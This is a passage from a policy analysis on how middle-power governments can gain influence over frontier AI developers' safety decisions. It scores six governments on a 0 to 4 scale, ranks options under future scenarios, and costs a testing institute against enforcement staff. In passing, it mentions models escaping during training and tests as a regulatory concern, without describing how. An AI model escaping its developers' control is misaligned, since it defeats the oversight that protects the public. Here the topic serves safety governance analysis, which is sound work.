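5. Write down the signs that would justify a change of course.

### Choosing a decision and listing assets

"Influence over AI safety" is too vague a goal unless the government specifies which developers it wants to influence, which decision, and what change it wants. For example, a government might want OpenAI and Anthropic to give outside evaluators four weeks with each new model before release. Schwab and colleagues relay evaluators' reports of currently getting days rather than weeks, so officials could easily tell whether they had succeeded. A government that mainly fears a model escaping during training would have to influence how developers build models, and few of the means available to middle powers take effect that early.

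The memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance is a good starting point for listing a country's assets. Its examples include scarce resources such as critical minerals and cheap energy, a market that developers depend on, and valuable local data that the country refines itself. For each asset, officials should write down who needs it, how soon those users could replace it, and how much withholding it would hurt the country itself.

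A good reputation may also help. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), which compares South Korea, Singapore and India, argues that technically capable middle powers can mediate and certify when the great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. This is plausible, but the role won't give Singapore much influence until the United States and China agree on something that needs verifying.

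It is less clear whether close ties to American developers belong on the list. Forethought recommends that middle powers host data centres, adopt frontier AI widely and buy shares in developers once they go public, partly because anyone who cut these countries off would then lose more. Developers may also welcome foreign data centres because they improve the developers' bargaining position with the US government. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) replies that tying European industry to American developers would lead to "further capture".

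Forethought may be right about access, but Caffarra's objection is stronger when the goal is safety. Widespread adoption should therefore count as an asset only if the country could switch suppliers, because otherwise it could not credibly threaten a ban.

### A scale from 0 to 4

| Score | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No means | None |
| 1 | A means on paper | A law, agreement or official promise that nobody has used |
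| 2 | A means used | Officials have tested a model, demanded information or opened an investigation |
| 3 | A developer's decision changed | Good reason to think the developer would otherwise have decided differently |
| 4 | The change held | The host government objected and the developer kept to the change anyway |

In September, the European Commission's spokesman said the AI Act was not "just a set of rules on paper anymore", as Cornelißen reports. That was true of the power to demand information, which the AI Office had used in August in letters titled, according to Mätzler, "Simple request for information". Those letters raised that power's score from 1 to 2, while the power to recall a model still scores 1.

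Adding the scores together would be misleading because the steps between them are unequal. Moving from 1 to 2 may take only one letter, while moving from 2 to 3 may take years. The scores also reflect only what has happened in public, so they understate a power that developers respect without officials having to use it.

A host government can't score 4 with its own developers, because there is no other host government to object. Its score also needs a separate note on whether it used its power for safety, because the scale measures only whether a government can change a decision. A host government can reach 3 by making a developer drop a safeguard or turn away a tester. Foreign governments can have bad aims too, but a host government has more power and more uses for it that compete with safety, including military ones.

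### Six governments scored

The table shows the highest score that any of a government's means of influence had reached by early December 2026. Scores for the United States and China measure influence over domestic developers, while scores for the other governments measure influence over foreign developers at or near the frontier. A second score in brackets means reasonable judges would differ on that cell.

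| | Build | Evaluate | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 (or 0): the June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from its newest models | 3: developers kept models from AISI after a White House request | 3: Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide |
| China | 2 (or 3): developers must screen training data | 2 (or 3): companies must test chatbots' answers before registration | 2 (or 3): public launches have to wait for registration |
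| EU | 2 (or 1): the Commission questioned developers about escapes during tests | 2: the AI Office sent formal requests for information | 1 (or 3): the Commission has never ordered a recall |
| UK | 0: no law covers training, and AISI has no statutory mandate | 2 (or 3): AISI finds flaws in unreleased models | 2 (or 3): Ofcom investigated X days before it restricted Grok |
| South Korea | 1: developers must reduce the risks of very large models | 1 (or 0): it is disputed whether the law requires tests | 3 (or 1): DeepSeek suspended downloads during a privacy inquiry |
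| Singapore | 0: no binding rule on training | 1 (or 2): nobody has to use its published test methods | 0 (or 1): no AI law on releases, though older internet laws might serve |

The American score for building depends on whether internal use counts. A score of 0 is the better choice for readers who care mainly about training, which no federal agency can stop.

China's rules must have changed what developers do, which would justify a 3, but no public case involves a dangerous capability. Beijing also may not want to use its powers to slow development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) describes official pushback against calls for a slowdown. Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical of the idea but don't reject it outright.

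The EU's score for building would fall to 1 if the AI Act doesn't cover models that escape during testing, a question that Euronews also raises. Its score for deployment would rise to 3 if Meta withheld some Llama models in 2024 because of European regulation, as the company claimed.

Britain probably deserves the higher score for evaluation, because developers have very likely fixed some of the flaws that AISI found. No public record links a particular fix to AISI, though. Ofcom's share of the credit for the change to Grok is harder to judge, because other governments acted at about the same time.

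South Korea scores higher than the EU on deployment, but its 3 comes entirely from a privacy case, and someone who counted only severe risks would give it a 1. Singapore's evaluation score rests partly on a promise in its 2023 AI strategy that the government itself will test frontier models. Singapore has since run joint tests on AI agents, but no developer is known to have changed a model because of them.

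None of the six scores a 4. Britain came closest in the autumn, when AISI regained early access to OpenAI's models, but by then the White House had reportedly dropped its objection.

The safety notes for the two hosts, the US and China, are unfavorable. The US order against Fable changed a release, but it is doubtful that it made severe harm less likely. The White House's request over AISI probably made testing worse while it lasted, because it removed a skilled tester. China has used its powers mostly for censorship, child protection and control over companies, so its scores are evidence of power but not of safer frontier models.

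### Carnegie's four scenarios

These scores describe 2026, and a means that works now may not work later. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) sorts possible futures into four scenarios by how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is.

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the leading companies are far ahead of their rivals. Performance depends on huge amounts of compute, and the leading companies learn to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access to the best systems. Allied governments may get some access, but the public will get very little.

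Judging by their names, "Tiered Access" combines slow progress with a large gap, "Transform or Die" combines fast progress with a small gap, and "Adopt for Advantage" combines slow progress with a small gap. The Carnegie article is about how middle powers can prosper and keep access to AI. The ranking below applies its scenarios to influence over safety instead, so it is a judgement Winter-Levy and colleagues may not share.

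| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Options for influence over safety, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Supply chokepoint, testing institute, market enforcement, joint model, national model |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Supply chokepoint, testing institute, joint model, market enforcement, national model |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Market enforcement, testing institute, supply chokepoint, joint model, national model |
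| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Market enforcement, testing institute, national model, supply chokepoint, joint model |

When the premium for using the best model is large, a country that bans it seriously damages its own economy, so developers have less reason to believe the threat of a ban. The most dangerous models may never go on public sale, and a law about products would then have little effect. In that case, a supply chokepoint is the best asset, because the United States needs it to stay ahead. If progress is slow, a joint project would have time to catch up.

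If the best models offer only a small premium over the others, hospitals and companies can switch cheaply, which makes a ban believable. The United States also has less to gain by making concessions to a supplier. If progress is also slow, a national model becomes more useful, because the country can afford to keep it close to the best. But influence over the leading developers matters less for safety when anyone can download a model almost as dangerous as theirs.

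A testing institute comes second in every row. It is seldom the most powerful option, but it can adapt because its staff can test American models by invitation and open-weight models without permission. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most, but few countries have one.

The premium may also differ between attackers and defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a country could lose access to frontier models for its own defence while attackers keep nearly the same capability. Such a country would badly need American models, but influence over American developers would do little to protect it.

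*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) provides a useful second test. It describes four futures, which depend on whether models become interchangeable and whether entering the market takes a lot of capital. In "Generic AI", training gets much cheaper and many companies catch up, while in "Big AI", costs keep rising and only the largest technology companies can compete. These two futures fit Carnegie's small and large premiums, respectively, fairly well.

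The other two scenarios are harder to fit into the ranking. In "Brent Crude AI", models are as interchangeable as oil but still very expensive to produce. A small premium would then strengthen market enforcement without making a national model affordable. In "Specialized Frontiers", different companies lead in different niches, so a middle power could host the developer of the best biology model, for example, and regulate it directly. A country with a strong lead in one field should therefore not rule out building just because it can't match OpenAI.

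### An extra $1 billion a year for five years

Suppose a middle power has an extra $1 billion a year for five years and wants frontier developers to give outside evaluators four weeks with each new model. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

- The country is a US ally with no frontier developer and no chokepoint in the chip supply chain.
- It provides 1% of OpenAI's revenue, or about $400 million a year at the company's third-quarter rate.
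- Its parliament has passed a law that can require tests and ban the sale of a model.
- Prices stay at 2026 levels, and private companies add nothing.
- Testers cost $500,000 a year each and enforcement staff $300,000, including overheads.
- The institute also spends $100 million a year on compute and test networks, and the enforcement body $40 million on lawyers and outside experts.
- A joint project costs $500 billion over four years, which is Leicht's estimate in the interview with Reed.

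| Option | Yearly cost | What it buys | Decisions it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| National model | $1bn | Probably a second-tier model | Building, evaluation and deployment of the country's own model |
| Testing institute | $250m | 300 testers, test networks and compute | Evaluation of foreign models, and sometimes their safeguards |
| Enforcement staff | $100m | 200 officials, lawyers and outside experts | Deployment in the country, and evaluation as a condition of sale |
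| Share in a joint project | $1bn | 0.8% of the budget over four years | Decisions about the project's own model, if it gets built |

The national model would have funding equal to about 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026. The full $5 billion is about 1.4 times the public money planned for South Korea's frontier project, so a second-tier result like South Korea's seems likely. The government could give evaluators as much time as it liked with the national model, but OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't have to do the same with theirs.

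The institute would have about three times as many technical staff as AISI for a quarter of the money. Compute for testing is a small part of the cost. At the median price of AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts on AISI's hardest network. Spending more than $250 million would probably achieve little, because the institute would still be short of early access to models, which it can't buy. It could make good use of four weeks with a model but couldn't insist on getting them.

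Officials could insist on four weeks of testing if the law let them ban a model, but otherwise they could only ask for it. A team of 200 would be more than five times the size of the European AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit. If the longer tests cost OpenAI $100 million a year, as in the contract example, it should accept them once it thinks the chance of a ban is above 25%. But a developer could also launch in the country three weeks later than elsewhere, and then the evaluators would get their four weeks only after the model had gone on sale in the United States.

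The joint project may never happen, and the country's share in it would be small. Four annual payments of $1 billion would cover 0.8% of the $500 billion total, and other governments would have to find the remaining $496 billion. By Leicht's estimate, a six-month delay would add costs equal to twenty times the money the country has available over five years. If all members had equal votes, the country would have far more influence than its money alone would give it, but only over the project's own model.

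For this country, the institute and the enforcement staff are the best choices. They work better together because the enforcement staff can demand time for tests, and the institute can supply evidence that would justify a ban. Together they would cost $350 million a year, or $560 million if staff cost twice as much as assumed.

That leaves $650 million a year on the original assumptions. The government could use it to make sure public services can change AI suppliers. If a full switch would cost $900 million, the money would cover it in about a year and a half, and a threatened ban would become much more believable. The government could also buy shares in a developer, but $5 billion would buy only 0.5% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a stake that small is unlikely to change a release. None of this would protect the country if the US government retaliated.

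Different assumptions can change the answer. A country with no prospect of passing the law should put the institute first and skip the enforcement staff. A country with a company like ASML might do better to spend part of the money on keeping that company's lead. A national model would become a competitive option only if the cost of staying at the frontier fell enormously.

### Signs that should change the choice

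A government should act before it knows how AI will develop. Winter-Levy and colleagues warn that countries that wait for complete clarity may act too late, and recommend keeping options open where the right choice is uncertain. A government can do this by committing money in stages and agreeing beforehand on what would justify moving it.

| Sign | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models fall more than a year behind the best | The premium is growing; invest more in supply chokepoints and guarantees of access |
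| Open-weight models come within weeks of the best | Bans become cheaper to carry out, but influence over the leading developers protects people less |
| The institute misses two major models in a row before release | Move some of its testers to open-weight models and models already on sale |
| The Commission orders changes to an American model | If the developer complies despite a US objection, market enforcement earns its first 4; if the Commission backs down, a smaller country should expect to fail too |
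| Several governments commit money to a joint project and sign contracts for chips | A share becomes worth considering, provided it comes with a say over safety |
| A domestic developer approaches the frontier | The country may soon be a host government and needs rules for training before then |

The thresholds of a year, a few weeks and two models are rough. In June, Andrew Strait estimated a gap of perhaps five to seven months, which falls between the first two thresholds.

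American politics could also affect the choice. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and EU leaders hope this will make a global agreement on AI easier, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. If Congress passed a law requiring outside testing before release, a middle power might gain more by getting its experts accepted as testers under that law than by enforcing a separate law at home.
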